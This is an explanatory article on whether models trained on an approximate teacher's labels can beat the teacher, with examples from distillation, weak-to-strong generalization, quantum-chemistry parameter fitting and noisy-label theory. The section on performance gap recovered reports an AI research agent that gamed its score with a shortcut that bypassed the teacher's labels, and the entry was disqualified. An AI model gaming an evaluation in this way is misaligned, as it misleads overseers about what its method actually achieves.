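# Can a Model Trained on an Approximate Teacher Become More Accurate Than the Teacher?

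## Teachers, students and the errors between them

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input with an answer, called a label. Some labels are observations, but observations are often slow or expensive to collect, so engineers instead use answers from an approximate source, such as a physics simulation, a smaller AI model or a person judging in a hurry. This source is called the teacher, and the model trained on its answers is the student. A teacher is also commonly called an oracle or, for AI systems, a supervisor, and scientists tend to call the student a surrogate or an emulator. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

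Every approximate teacher makes errors. If a student can avoid some of them, it may predict better than the teacher using only the teacher's labels, which are easy to produce. Otherwise, better predictions require new measurements.

*DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes how Uber predicts arrival times. A routing engine divides the road network into short segments, estimates how long each takes to drive, finds the best path and adds up the times. The total can be well off because drivers take other routes or make mistakes, and because it covers the trip between two neighbourhoods but not any time spent looking for parking. An engineer could train a model on the engine's estimates, which are available for any pair of addresses at any hour, or on recorded arrival times, which exist only for trips somebody took but include the parking. Uber trained its model on the recorded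 times, with the engine's estimate as a starting point, and the model's predictions had a lower average error than the engine's.

Hydrologists face the same choice. The river-flow emulator in *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) learned from the output of GloFAS, a global flood-forecasting simulation, rather than from river gauges, whose records are heterogeneous. *Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation* (2026) uses both kinds of label. Its flood-depth emulator learned from a simulator across the map, except at the one point with a gauge, where the training target was a depth derived from the gauge reading. The researchers trained it on floods up to a given year and tested it on the following year's, for 2013 through 2019. At the gauge, its predictions were within about a centimetre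 of the gauge-derived depth on average, while the simulator was often further off. Over the rest of the map, it agreed closely with the simulator. A single gauge is thin evidence, but the network's predictions matched whichever source supplied the labels. Computational chemists have long had to choose between fitting methods that need less computation to better calculations and fitting them to experiment.

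The truth is the quantity one wants to predict, whether or not anyone can observe it. A measured outcome is an observation of the truth made without using the teacher. The two differ because instruments and records have errors. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, treats a true value as "in practice, unknowable". Accuracy is how closely a prediction matches the truth, and fidelity is how closely the student reproduces the teacher. A model that matched the time estimates of Uber's routing engine to the second would have perfect fidelity, but its estimates would still leave out parking.

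The same dictionary divides error into two parts by how it behaves when a measurement is repeated. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Random error varies unpredictably, and metrologists generally assume that it averages to zero. Many simulations give the same answer every time on the same input, so under this definition all of their error would be systematic. But a student learns from many cases, so the relevant repetition is across similar cases. Teacher error is systematic if it recurs whenever the same kind of case recurs, as the missing parking minutes do at every crowded restaurant. It is random if it varies unpredictably between similar cases and averages to zero, as when noisy traffic readings lengthen some estimates and shorten others.

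### The error identity

Write y for the truth in some case, t for the teacher's answer and s for the student's. The teacher's error is e = t − y. The student's departure from the teacher is d = s − t. Adding them gives the student's own error, s − y = e + d. Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives

mean squared error of the student = |e|² + |d|² + 2⟨d,e⟩

Here |e|² is the average of e² over the cases, which is the teacher's own mean squared error, |d|² is the average of d², and ⟨d,e⟩ is the average of the product of d and e. The student is more accurate than the teacher exactly when the last two terms together are negative:

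|d|² + 2⟨d,e⟩ < 0

The derivation holds for any kind of student model, any training method and any source of teacher error. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove the relation in a slightly different form, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an equivalent one for students that learn by a linear rule.

Suppose the truth is 10 and the teacher answers 13, so e = 3 and the teacher's squared error is 9. The outcomes for several possible students are as follows.

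| Student's answer | d | d² | 2de | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | −1 | 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 10 | −3 | 9 | −18 | 0 |
| 7 | −6 | 36 | −36 | 9 |
| 6 | −7 | 49 | −42 | 16 |
| 14 | +1 | 1 | +6 | 16 |

The students at 12 and 14 have the same fidelity, since each is one unit from the teacher, but the student at 12 cuts the squared error from 9 to 4, while the one at 14 raises it to 16. A student that moves toward the truth can even overshoot it and still be more accurate than the teacher, as long as it moves by less than twice the teacher's error.

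Over many cases, the student's departures from the teacher, d, will rarely all be in the direction that corrects the teacher's errors, e, so the student can depart less before it stops beating the teacher. Let c be −⟨d,e⟩ divided by |d||e|. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 if the departures run exactly opposite to the errors and 0 if the two are unrelated. The student beats the teacher when |d| < 2c|e|. The best size of departure is c|e|, which leaves a mean squared error of |e|²(1 − c²). If |e| is 3 and c is 0.5, any departure smaller than 3 helps, but even the best one, 1.5, only reduces the mean squared error from 9 to 6.75.

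A perfect copy has d = 0 and the same error as the teacher. An imperfect copy can do better, but not if its departures from the teacher are unrelated to the teacher's errors. In that case c is 0, the cross term vanishes, and the student's error is |e|² + |d|², which is larger than the teacher's. For the student to be more accurate than the teacher, something must make its departures point towards the truth, even though the training labels contain only the teacher's approximation of it.

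Several things could make a student more accurate than its teacher. Random errors in the labels may cancel when the student fits many cases at once. The student may not copy some of the teacher's errors because it cannot represent them. It may already have better information from earlier training, which the labels bring out. Several teachers may err in different directions, or a few measurements may indicate which way to correct. In every case, the student improves on the teacher only if ⟨d,e⟩ is negative enough to outweigh |d|².

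### Fidelity and accuracy in experiments

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity and accuracy separately for image classifiers. One of their measures of fidelity was the share of test images on which teacher and student choose the same class. In their simplest experiment, the teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it classified 84% to 86% of new ones correctly. They then trained an identical network, the student, on the teacher's answers to a far larger set of images. When that set was large enough, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, and its accuracy matched the teacher's to within the variation between runs.

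Stanton and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. They again distilled a network into another with the same architecture, but this time the student was more accurate than its teacher. When they enlarged the training set with artificial images, fidelity rose and accuracy fell back towards the teacher's level. On balance, the student's disagreements with the teacher had been corrections, and closer imitation removed them. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly finds, in a theoretical analysis, that a strong student allowed to overfit a weak teacher's labels converges to the teacher's performance when data is unlimited.

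Higher fidelity can also go with higher accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues replaced the single teacher with an ensemble of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly with fidelity. The ensemble was considerably more accurate than the student, so most of the student's departures from it were mistakes. Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation, particularly on small datasets, while *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models. These findings need not conflict, because fidelity determines the size of d but not its direction.

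A student's fidelity, the share of questions on which it agrees with its teacher, does not determine its accuracy. Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a student agrees with it on 74, a fidelity of 74%. On each of the other 26 questions, one of them is right and the other is wrong. The student scores 96 if it corrects the teacher on all 26, 44 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one on all 26, and 80 if it makes 18 corrections and 8 new errors.

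The distillation loss measures only the student's distance from the teacher, so it cannot show how accurate the student is. Hara and Hino constructed an extreme case with three small neural networks representing the truth, the teacher and the student. The truth network contains a factor that the teacher lacks. As they strengthened this factor, the student's training and its distance from the teacher stayed exactly the same, while its error against the truth kept growing.

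### What counts as exceeding a teacher

The identity compares averages, so a student can have a lower average error than its teacher and still be less accurate on particular cases. Suppose the teacher's errors on two cases are 3 and 1, and the student's are 1 and 2. The student's mean squared error is 2.5, compared with the teacher's 5, but anyone who depends on the second case is worse off with the student. The comparison also depends on the mix of cases. If the second kind of case becomes five times as common as the first, the teacher has the lower mean squared error.

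With several teachers, it is also unclear which of them the student has to beat. Suppose the truth is 10 and two teachers answer 13 and 8. A student trained on the first teacher that answers 12.5 is more accurate than that teacher but less accurate than the second, so anyone with access to the second should use it directly. A student that answers 11 is more accurate than either teacher but less accurate than their average, 10.5.

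The most demanding comparison is with the same student trained on true labels. Li and Cai show that a student can beat its own source of labels, beat the best single teacher or match the true-label student, and that none of these implies another. They also show that a student trained by a teacher can outperform the true-label student. In their example, the learning rule halves every label. If the truth is 1, training on the truth yields 0.5, while training on a teacher that wrongly answers 2 yields exactly 1. The teacher's error cancels the student's by coincidence, so this effect shouldn't be relied on.

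### Performance gap recovered

The usual yardstick for the last comparison comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI of strong language models trained on the labels of weaker ones. Weak-to-strong generalization is the case in which the stronger model, trained only on the weaker model's labels, becomes more accurate than the weaker model. To measure how far it gets, Burns and colleagues use three figures: the accuracy of the weak teacher, the accuracy of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and the accuracy of the same student trained on true labels, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the first to the last that weak training covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as

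PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A student at 65% in the same example would have a PGR of −0.25. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student was less accurate than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of artificially corrupted photographs. Values above 1 are possible because a student can exceed the ceiling accuracy. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 70%, 71% and 72% again give 0.5, although the student has gained only one point, which might be chance, so a PGR means little without the three accuracies. All three have to be measured on a test set with true labels, even when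 the student never trains on any.

PGR also does not show where an improvement came from. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used it to score training methods for a small teacher and a larger student on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four known methods, while nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on a separate set of mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It had the student pick that answer without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified the entry because any accuracy it gained did not come from the teacher's labels.

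## Semi-empirical chemistry fitted to calculations or to experiment

Chemists use quantum mechanics to calculate how strongly atoms bind, what shape a molecule takes and how much heat a reaction gives off. They can solve the equations exactly only for a single electron, so every useful method is an approximation, and the better ones take far more computing time. An ab initio calculation works from these equations without any parameters fitted to experiment. A semi-empirical method replaces the slowest parts of such a calculation with fitted parameters.

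Developers can fit those parameters either to a better calculation, which then acts as the teacher, or to measurements, with no teacher. Chemists have done both since the 1960s, sometimes with very similar equations.

### Hartree–Fock and the dropped integrals

Most semi-empirical methods simplify the Hartree–Fock method. Douglas Hartree formulated its first version in 1927, according to the history *Chemical Bonding*. The calculation holds the atomic nuclei still and assigns each electron an orbital, a function that describes where the electron is likely to be. Each orbital is a weighted sum of simpler functions centred on the atoms, called basis functions. The computer starts with a guess at the orbitals and calculates the average electric field acting on each electron from the nuclei and the other electrons. It then finds the best orbitals for that field, recalculates the field from them,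 and repeats until the orbitals and the field stop changing.

Electrons repel each other and keep apart from moment to moment, but Hartree–Fock treats each electron as responding only to the average distribution of the others. Chemists call the missing effect electron correlation. For the hydrogen molecule, Hartree–Fock gives a bond energy of about 84 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), while the true figure is about 109. Correlation also causes dispersion, a weak attraction between neighbouring molecules that Hartree–Fock misses. Other ab initio methods include correlation but take more computation. One of them, coupled cluster, is accurate enough that chemists often use it as the reference for judging other methods. Density functional theory (DFT) takes less computation than these methods. It calculates the energy from the density of the electrons, using an approximate formula called a functional,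 such as the widely used B3LYP.

Much of the work in a Hartree–Fock calculation goes into two-electron integrals. Each integral gives the repulsion between two clouds of charge. Each cloud is the product of two basis functions, so one integral can involve functions on as many as four atoms. The number of integrals grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of basis functions, so doubling the size of a molecule means computing about 16 times as many.

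Semi-empirical methods usually neglect the integrals that involve three or four atoms, as the review *Carbon Nanodots from an In Silico Perspective* describes. They approximate some of the other integrals or replace them with parameters, and they treat only the outer electrons, which form bonds. The most frequently used methods follow neglect of diatomic differential overlap (NDDO), which drops every integral in which either charge cloud combines functions from two different atoms. The remaining integrals describe the repulsion between clouds that each sit on one atom, and their number grows only as the square of the molecule's size. The older CNDO scheme (complete neglect of differential overlap) also drops clouds that combine two different functions on the same atom.

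Most NDDO methods in use descend from MNDO, which Michael Dewar and Walter Thiel published in 1977. MNDO describes each element with up to 12 numbers, such as the energy of an electron in each of the atom's orbitals, the size of the orbitals, and how strongly they bond to orbitals on other atoms. Dewar and Thiel fitted seven of the 12 and took the other five from atomic spectra. AM1 (1985) and PM3 (1989) use nearly the same equations, with extra terms that adjust the repulsion between atoms.

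### How the fitting works

*Optimization of Parameters for Semiempirical Methods I. Method* (Stewart, 1989) describes how James Stewart developed PM3, the predecessor of his PM6 and PM7 methods. He first assembled about 400 reference values, almost all of them measured. They included heats of formation (the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements), dipole moments (how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread), ionisation potentials (the energy needed to remove an electron) and geometries. In a few cases where measurements were missing or poor, he used high-level ab initio results.

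These quantities have different units, so he multiplied each by a weight before comparing them. The error function is then a single number,

S = Σ [w × (calculated value − reference value)]²

summed over the whole reference set. The default weight w was 1 for each kcal/mol in a heat of formation, 20 for each debye in a dipole moment and 10 for each electronvolt in an ionisation potential. A heat of formation that is off by 3 kcal/mol therefore adds 9 to S, and an ionisation potential off by half an electronvolt adds 25. Stewart raised the weight for some compounds because of their chemical importance, benzene among them.

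Stewart then searched for the parameters that make S as small as possible. Recalculating every molecule after each small change to the parameters would have been far too slow, since the geometries alone took about 24 hours. But over a small range, each calculated property changes almost linearly with each parameter. Stewart used this linear approximation to take many quick steps, reran the full calculation to correct the accumulated error, and repeated the cycle. This let him adjust 198 parameters at once.

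He then tested the fitted method on a wider range of compounds. The reference set had contained no organic polynitro compounds (molecules with several nitro groups), and the method predicted their heats of formation very badly. When he added a few of them and refitted, the errors for these compounds fell considerably, and the fit to the original compounds was no worse. Two markedly different sets of parameters had therefore fitted the original data equally well, so the better set could not be identified from those data alone.

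Stewart also found the opposite fault, in which some of the extra repulsion terms had narrowed until they acted only at the length of one bond in one compound. Removing such a term raised that compound's error from zero to tens of kcal/mol but changed no other prediction. Because the term had fitted only a single reference value, he limited how narrow these terms could become.

A compound used to fit a method can no longer serve as an independent test of it. For MNDO, Dewar and Thiel fitted 22 parameters to 32 compounds and surveyed 138 molecules. In *Computational chemistry methods based on MNDO and tools for improving their accuracy*, Stewart (2026) says he now reuses the fitting data when he measures a method's accuracy. He justifies this on the grounds that the fitting data outnumber the parameters by at least ten to one and that the surveys are much larger than the fitting sets. With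 those ratios, the method is unlikely to have memorised individual values, but it could still be inaccurate for a kind of molecule missing from both the fitting set and the survey, as polynitro compounds once were.

### Fitting to calculations

John Pople's group developed CNDO in the mid-1960s. They took its atomic energies from measured properties of atoms but chose its bonding parameters to reproduce Hartree–Fock calculations on small molecules, so Hartree–Fock was the teacher for the bonds. A perfect fit would have reproduced Hartree–Fock's results, including their lack of correlation energy. CNDO also drops some integrals, and the resulting errors could have made it more accurate than Hartree–Fock only by luck.

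Another family of methods simplifies DFT instead. Density functional tight binding (DFTB) expands the energy in a series around a reference electron density and keeps only the first few terms. *Comparative Analysis of GFN Methods in Geometry Optimization* (2025) describes how the GFN-xTB methods follow from DFTB. GFN stands for geometries, frequencies and noncovalent interactions, and Stefan Grimme's group fitted the methods mainly to values of these calculated with DFT and more accurate methods. Element-by-element fits of DFTB are similar. *Parametrization of Zirconium for DFTB3/3OB* reports using both a DFT functional and an ab initio method that includes electron correlation.

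Chemists often test such methods against calculations too. *Comparative Analysis of GFN Methods in Geometry Optimization* compares the shapes that GFN methods predict for small organic semiconductor molecules with those from DFT, so it measures how closely the methods match DFT rather than how accurate they are.

The newest method in this line is *g-xTB* (2025), which covers the elements from hydrogen to lawrencium. Its developers aimed to match ωB97M-V, one of the more accurate functionals, at the speed of tight binding. They trained it on very diverse molecules, including "mindless molecules", which a computer assembles at random so that the set is not limited to structures a chemist would think of. On about 32,000 relative energies, it often halved the average error of its predecessor, GFN2-xTB. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 test sets, its weighted average error was 9.3 kcal/mol,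 comparable to low-cost DFT. (The weighting scales up the errors in sets where the energies are small.) ωB97M-V scores below 4, so g-xTB is still much less accurate on this benchmark than the functional it was meant to match. The reference values in GMTKN55 come mostly from coupled-cluster calculations, which are more accurate than either method.

Inheriting a teacher's errors does little harm if the teacher is good enough. PM6 barely represented the attraction between neighbouring molecules, so Pavel Hobza's group added terms for dispersion and hydrogen bonds, drawing on high-level ab initio results. *Optimization of parameters for semiempirical methods VI* (Stewart, 2012) compares methods on S22, a set of 22 pairs of molecules with coupled-cluster reference energies. The average error was 3.17 kcal/mol for PM6, 0.36 for the corrected version, PM6-DH2, and 0.7 for B3LYP with its own dispersion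 correction. Although PM6-DH2 is built on a simplified form of Hartree–Fock, which omits dispersion, it was closer to the reference than B3LYP, which takes far more computation.

Stewart's figures for individual pairs of molecules show how much the choice of teacher matters. For two benzene molecules stacked face to face, the coupled-cluster reference is an attraction of 2.7 kcal/mol. PM6-DH2 gives an attraction of about 3.6 kcal/mol, while B3LYP without a dispersion correction gives a repulsion of about 2.3 kcal/mol. A method that faithfully reproduced this B3LYP result would also predict that the molecules repel each other.

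### What a fit to experiment absorbs

A measured heat of formation includes effects that a basic quantum calculation leaves out. An ab initio total energy describes motionless nuclei at absolute zero, according to *Heats of Formation versus Total Energies* from OpenMOPAC, which distributes MOPAC, the program that runs Stewart's methods. Real nuclei vibrate even at absolute zero, which adds zero-point energy, and measurements usually refer to room temperature, where molecules also move and rotate. Ab initio chemists calculate these contributions separately and add them to the total energy.

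MOPAC does not. OpenMOPAC's *Calculation of ΔHf* gives its formula for the heat of formation:

ΔHf = (E_elect + E_nuc) − Σ E_isol + Σ E_atom

The first bracket is the calculated energy of the electrons and nuclei in the molecule. The formula then subtracts the calculated energies of the separate atoms and adds the measured heats needed to make those atoms from the elements. It has no term for vibration or temperature, yet MOPAC treats the result as the heat of formation at 298 kelvin (about 25 °C), so the parameters have to account for the missing contributions.

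For example, splitting the hydrogen molecule at room temperature takes about 104 kcal/mol of heat. This is less than the bond energy of 109, mostly because the molecule already has some vibrational energy. Hartree–Fock gives a bond energy of 84. A method built on Hartree–Fock and fitted to the measured heat therefore has to add about 25 kcal/mol for the missing correlation and subtract about 5 for vibration and temperature. The fit adjusts the parameters to bring the answer as close as possible to 104, without separating the two corrections.

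Stewart gave a general account of this in his 1989 paper. He argued that, because measured values reflect everything that happens in a real molecule, each parameter fitted to them also represents other effects that change the energy in a similar way. For example, Dewar's group added extra repulsion terms to AM1 to correct excessive repulsion between atoms, but these terms can also substitute for dispersion.

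This works best when the missing energy follows a regular pattern. Each carbon–hydrogen bond adds roughly the same zero-point energy across organic molecules, so a slight change to the parameters for carbon and hydrogen can account for it. If an effect resembles none of the terms in the equations, fitting to any data will leave it missing. For example, Dewar and Thiel fitted MNDO to experiment, but it still had almost no attraction between separate molecules. Over the following decades, developers tried to imitate that attraction by altering the repulsion between atoms, with only minor success. They solved the problem by adding explicit terms for the attraction.

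### Accuracy on simple organic molecules

*Optimization of parameters for semiempirical methods V* (Stewart, 2007) and Stewart's 2012 paper compare semi-empirical methods with Hartree–Fock and B3LYP on the heats of formation of simple organic compounds, for which good measurements are relatively plentiful. The table gives each method's mean absolute error in kcal/mol.

| Method | 2007 survey, 1,373 compounds | 2012 survey, 1,366 compounds |
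|---|---|---|
| PM7 | – | 4.01 |
| PM6 | 4.4 | 4.42 |
| RM1 (a refit of AM1) | 5.0 | – |
| B3LYP | 5.2 | 5.14 |
| PM3 | 6.3 | – |
| Hartree–Fock | 7.4 | 7.34 |
| AM1 | 10.0 | – |

PM6 and PM7 omit most of the integrals in a Hartree–Fock calculation, yet their errors are only a little over half as large. A method that only reproduced Hartree–Fock would have an error near 7.4. But fitting to experiment was not enough by itself, because AM1, which Dewar's group fitted to measurements, did worse than Hartree–Fock. RM1 halved AM1's error by using better parameters in the same equations, so much of AM1's disadvantage came from the fitting.

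The comparison with B3LYP is less secure. Stewart used a small basis set for both ab initio methods, and larger basis sets and newer functionals can do better. He also left out zero-point and thermal energies, assuming that a fitted constant for each element would account for them. PM6 and PM7 had an advantage on the molecules in his surveys whose measured values had helped to set their parameters. In these tables, B3LYP is more accurate than Hartree–Fock and PM6 is more accurate than B3LYP, but PM6's lead is under 1 kcal/mol and could easily change with a different test.

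### Errors that cancel

A method fitted to a total can get that total right while its parts are wrong. Suppose a calculation misses 10 kcal/mol of attraction in every molecule of the reference set, and the fit compensates by making the bonds in each molecule 10 kcal/mol too strong in total. The heats of formation will be correct. Adding the missing attraction later will improve the physics but make each heat of formation 10 kcal/mol too low.

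Something similar happened to PM6. PM6-D3H4, a later relative of PM6-DH2, adds corrected dispersion and hydrogen-bond terms to PM6 without changing the original parameters. It describes the forces between molecules much better than PM6 does. But in a survey of 2,176 values, Stewart found that its average error in heats of formation was 13.2 kcal/mol, compared with 6.4 for PM6. The original fit had already made PM6's heats of formation neither too high nor too low on average, so the added attraction made them too negative. When Stewart refitted all the parameters together with the new terms, the resulting method, PM6-ORG, had an average error of 7.2 kcal/mol.

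Cancellation also depends on the mix of atoms and distances in the reference set. PM6 was fitted to over 9,000 values, almost all for separate molecules and ions. In a crystal, each atom has many neighbours just beyond bonding distance, where the fit had barely constrained the forces. PM6 also contained an error in its electrostatic terms that is negligible in a molecule but grows without limit in a solid. Its average error on the heats of formation of 676 solids was 558 kcal/mol. A few very large errors inflate that average, but the median error was still about 30 kcal/mol. Stewart wrote in 2012 that PM6 had proved useful for the kinds of species in its reference set but "essentially useless for all other systems".

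That judgement is harsh, given how many chemists kept using PM6, but some of PM6's failures are basic. OpenMOPAC's *PM6 accuracy* lists dozens of known severe errors. In PM6, two sodium ions, which carry the same charge and should repel each other, bind because the fitted repulsion between them is too weak. Several other pairs of atoms, such as bromine and nitrogen, also attract each other where they should not. Most of these faults were easy to correct, but users found them only after Stewart published the method.

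For PM7 he corrected the electrostatics and added reference values for the repulsion between atoms 2 to 4 ångströms apart, chosen to give crystals the right spacing. The median error on the same solids fell to about 11 kcal/mol.

Developers can also make the equations more accurate, which leaves less error for the parameters to compensate for. Thiel's OMx methods restore an effect that NDDO neglects, the increase in energy caused by overlap between orbitals on different atoms. They were more accurate than the other semi-empirical methods of their time, but Stewart reports that the extra computation needed to find the forces on the atoms discouraged further work. *g-xTB* likewise adds physical terms that GFN2-xTB lacked and trains on more varied molecules.

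### Why reference sets now mix measurements and calculations

Developers use calculated values partly because measurements are scarce. Fitting requires heats of formation for small molecules in the gas phase, but only about 20 of the first 83 elements, and almost no metals, have suitable gas-phase compounds, according to Stewart's 2026 paper. The weak interaction energies between pairs of molecules are also hard to measure accurately, and Stewart took the reaction barriers for PM7-TS, a version of PM7 for reaction rates, entirely from 97 high-level calculations. Modern semi-empirical methods are therefore fitted to measurements for some properties and to a teacher's calculations for others. With neural networks, researchers can instead train on DFT and then correct the result with measurements.

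Filling gaps in this way can bring a teacher's errors into a method otherwise fitted to experiment. OpenMOPAC's *Note regarding large errors for all elements (all data)* (2013) describes how Stewart extended the reference set for PM6 with values from a relatively quick DFT calculation. While developing PM7, he found strong evidence that many of these values were badly wrong, particularly for ions. One was the heat of formation of the hexacyanoferrate ion, an iron atom surrounded by six cyanide groups. When he fitted the parameters to the DFT value, every attempt to model solid potassium hexacyanoferrate gave bad results, but they became much better after he removed the ion from the reference set.

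Stewart left many such values out of the fit for PM7 but kept them in the published comparison. Over 4,369 species across all the elements, PM7's average error was 12.0 kcal/mol and PM6's was 8.4. PM6's score partly reflects its fidelity to the DFT values, since Stewart had fitted it to many of them. In 2013 he hoped that new evidence would show those values to be wrong and so vindicate PM7. The DFT values did prove a poor guide to the accuracy of either method, but a 2020 revision of the note reports that PM7's faults were, in general, real.

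Published measurements also contain errors. In 2004 Stewart identified 20 suspect heats of formation in the WebBook, a widely used collection maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In each case the published value disagreed with both a semi-empirical calculation and the values for closely related compounds. One article gave the heat of formation of o-tert-butyl-p-cresol as +207.0 kilojoules per mole, while the calculation gave −209.2. The published value was missing its minus sign, and with the sign restored, the two differed by 2.2. A method with a few parameters for each element cannot easily fit one misprint among thousands of values, so its prediction can be more accurate than an isolated bad label.

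Stewart now considers errors in the experimental reference data the largest source of error in semi-empirical methods, and he expects the greatest improvement to come from replacing those data with high-level ab initio results. This reverses the usual preference for measurements, but it requires calculations accurate to within 1 kcal/mol, far better than the quick DFT values that caused errors in PM6. Chemists can check that accuracy for compounds of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, where reliable measurements exist. Stewart acknowledges that it may be difficult to confirm for elements with no gas-phase compounds to measure, which most need calculated values.

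## Random errors average out and systematic errors are copied

A single misprint in the reference data hardly affects a semi-empirical method, but if every label for a class of compounds contained the same mistake, the fit would reproduce it. A neural network has enough parameters to fit far more complicated patterns, including patterns in its teacher's mistakes, but it learns those mistakes only if they recur.

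### The teacher's average answer

Suppose a teacher labels the same input many times, and its answers t vary around an average m with variance v. If the student answers s, its average squared distance from the labels is

average of (s − t)² = (s − m)² + v

The student cannot change v, so the loss is smallest when it answers m. With squared loss and unlimited labels, a student flexible enough to represent any pattern therefore converges to the teacher's average answer for each input. (Other losses can have other targets. Absolute error, for example, leads to the median.)

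Suppose the teacher's answers to an input have mean m and variance v, and the student learns to predict m. If the truth is y, the teacher's mean squared error is (m − y)² + v and the student's is (m − y)². Training removes the random error but leaves the difference m − y, which is called the teacher's bias at that input.

For example, suppose the teacher's bias is 2 and its noise has a standard deviation of 3. Its mean squared error is then 2² + 3² = 13. A student that memorises a single label has the same error. A student that averages nine labels reduces the noise variance to a ninth, so its error is 4 + 9/9 = 5. With 90 labels the error is 4.1, and no number of labels brings it below 4. In the error identity, the student's departures in the limit are the teacher's noise with the sign reversed, so |d|² = 9 and ⟨d,e⟩ = −9, which gives the student an error of 13 + 9 − 18 = 4.

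The nine labels can come from nine different inputs. If those inputs are so similar that the truth and the bias barely change between them, a smooth curve fitted to their labels averages the noise just as well. Errors can also average out across several teachers, if the teachers err in different directions.

If a teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, as many simulations do, a flexible student with unlimited labels eventually copies it perfectly. Such a teacher's errors can cancel only if the student treats neighbouring inputs alike.

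### Labels that are right or wrong

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, about 70% of the labels are right for every kind of question, so a student that learns to give the more common label will be right almost every time. But suppose the teacher is instead wrong on every question of one recognisable kind, such as those containing a negation, and these make up 30% of the total. The student will learn the wrong answers to those questions and will also be right only 70% of the time.

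The student can recover the truth this way only if the teacher is more likely to give the true label than the false one at each input. The teacher's overall accuracy does not show whether this holds. A teacher that is right 55% of the time on every kind of question can train a nearly perfect student, given enough labels. But a teacher that is right on 95% of questions and always wrong on a recognisable 5% trains a student that is also right on 95%.

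A student can also end up less accurate than its teacher. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher labels each easy question correctly 80% of the time and each hard one correctly 40% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 60%. A student that always gives the more common of the teacher's two labels for each question gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it scores 50%.

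Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved the classic result for random mistakes. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight from the results of past searches. Occasionally a search misses a hidden stash or finds contraband that somebody planted on an innocent traveller. In their model, each search result, or label, is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the traveller. The official has a finite list of possible rules, one of them correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

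To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong about a share q of travellers. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. The probability of this is

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = η + q(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has q = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is below one half, every rule with a larger q disagrees more often. When 30% of labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 34%. With perfect labels the figures would be 0% and 10%, so the noise narrows the gap from 10 percentage points to 4, and the official needs more examples to detect it. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 6 when 30% of labels are wrong, 100 at 45% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50% the labels contain no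 information, and above that the opposite rule disagrees with fewer labels than the correct one.

The proof fails if the mistakes depend on the traveller. If inspectors never searched anyone in a pilot's uniform and recorded them all as innocent, the rule with the fewest disagreements would treat every pilot as innocent, and more records would only reinforce that mistake. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary chooses some of the examples and their labels. In that model, for a wide range of problems, no method can guarantee an error rate below the share of examples the adversary controls.

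*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the error rate can vary from input to input, provided it stays below one half. Any method that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels then also converges to the best one for the true labels.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that with more than two classes, the true label only has to be the most common one. The margin can be very small. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, so the correct label made up about 11% of the labels and each wrong one about 10%. A network trained this way still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly, though training with this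 much noise took considerably more data.

Where the most common label is wrong, no method can reliably recover the truth from the labels alone. Zhu and colleagues calculate that if the labels are uninformative or misleading on 30% of yes-or-no questions, no method can guarantee fewer than 15% additional errors. Random guessing on those questions would give that rate, but only if they could be identified. A student that fits the labels as they stand makes at most 30% additional errors in the limit, and Zhu and colleagues show that this approach is close to the best possible.

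*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a similar limit that is proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. It concludes that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean ones or strong assumptions about the data. Angluin and Laird's result is compatible with this because they made such an assumption, that the mistakes are spread evenly. Someone who knows only that 30% of labels are wrong cannot tell from the labels whether the mistakes are scattered or all fall on the same kind of question.

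### Potentials trained on quantum Monte Carlo

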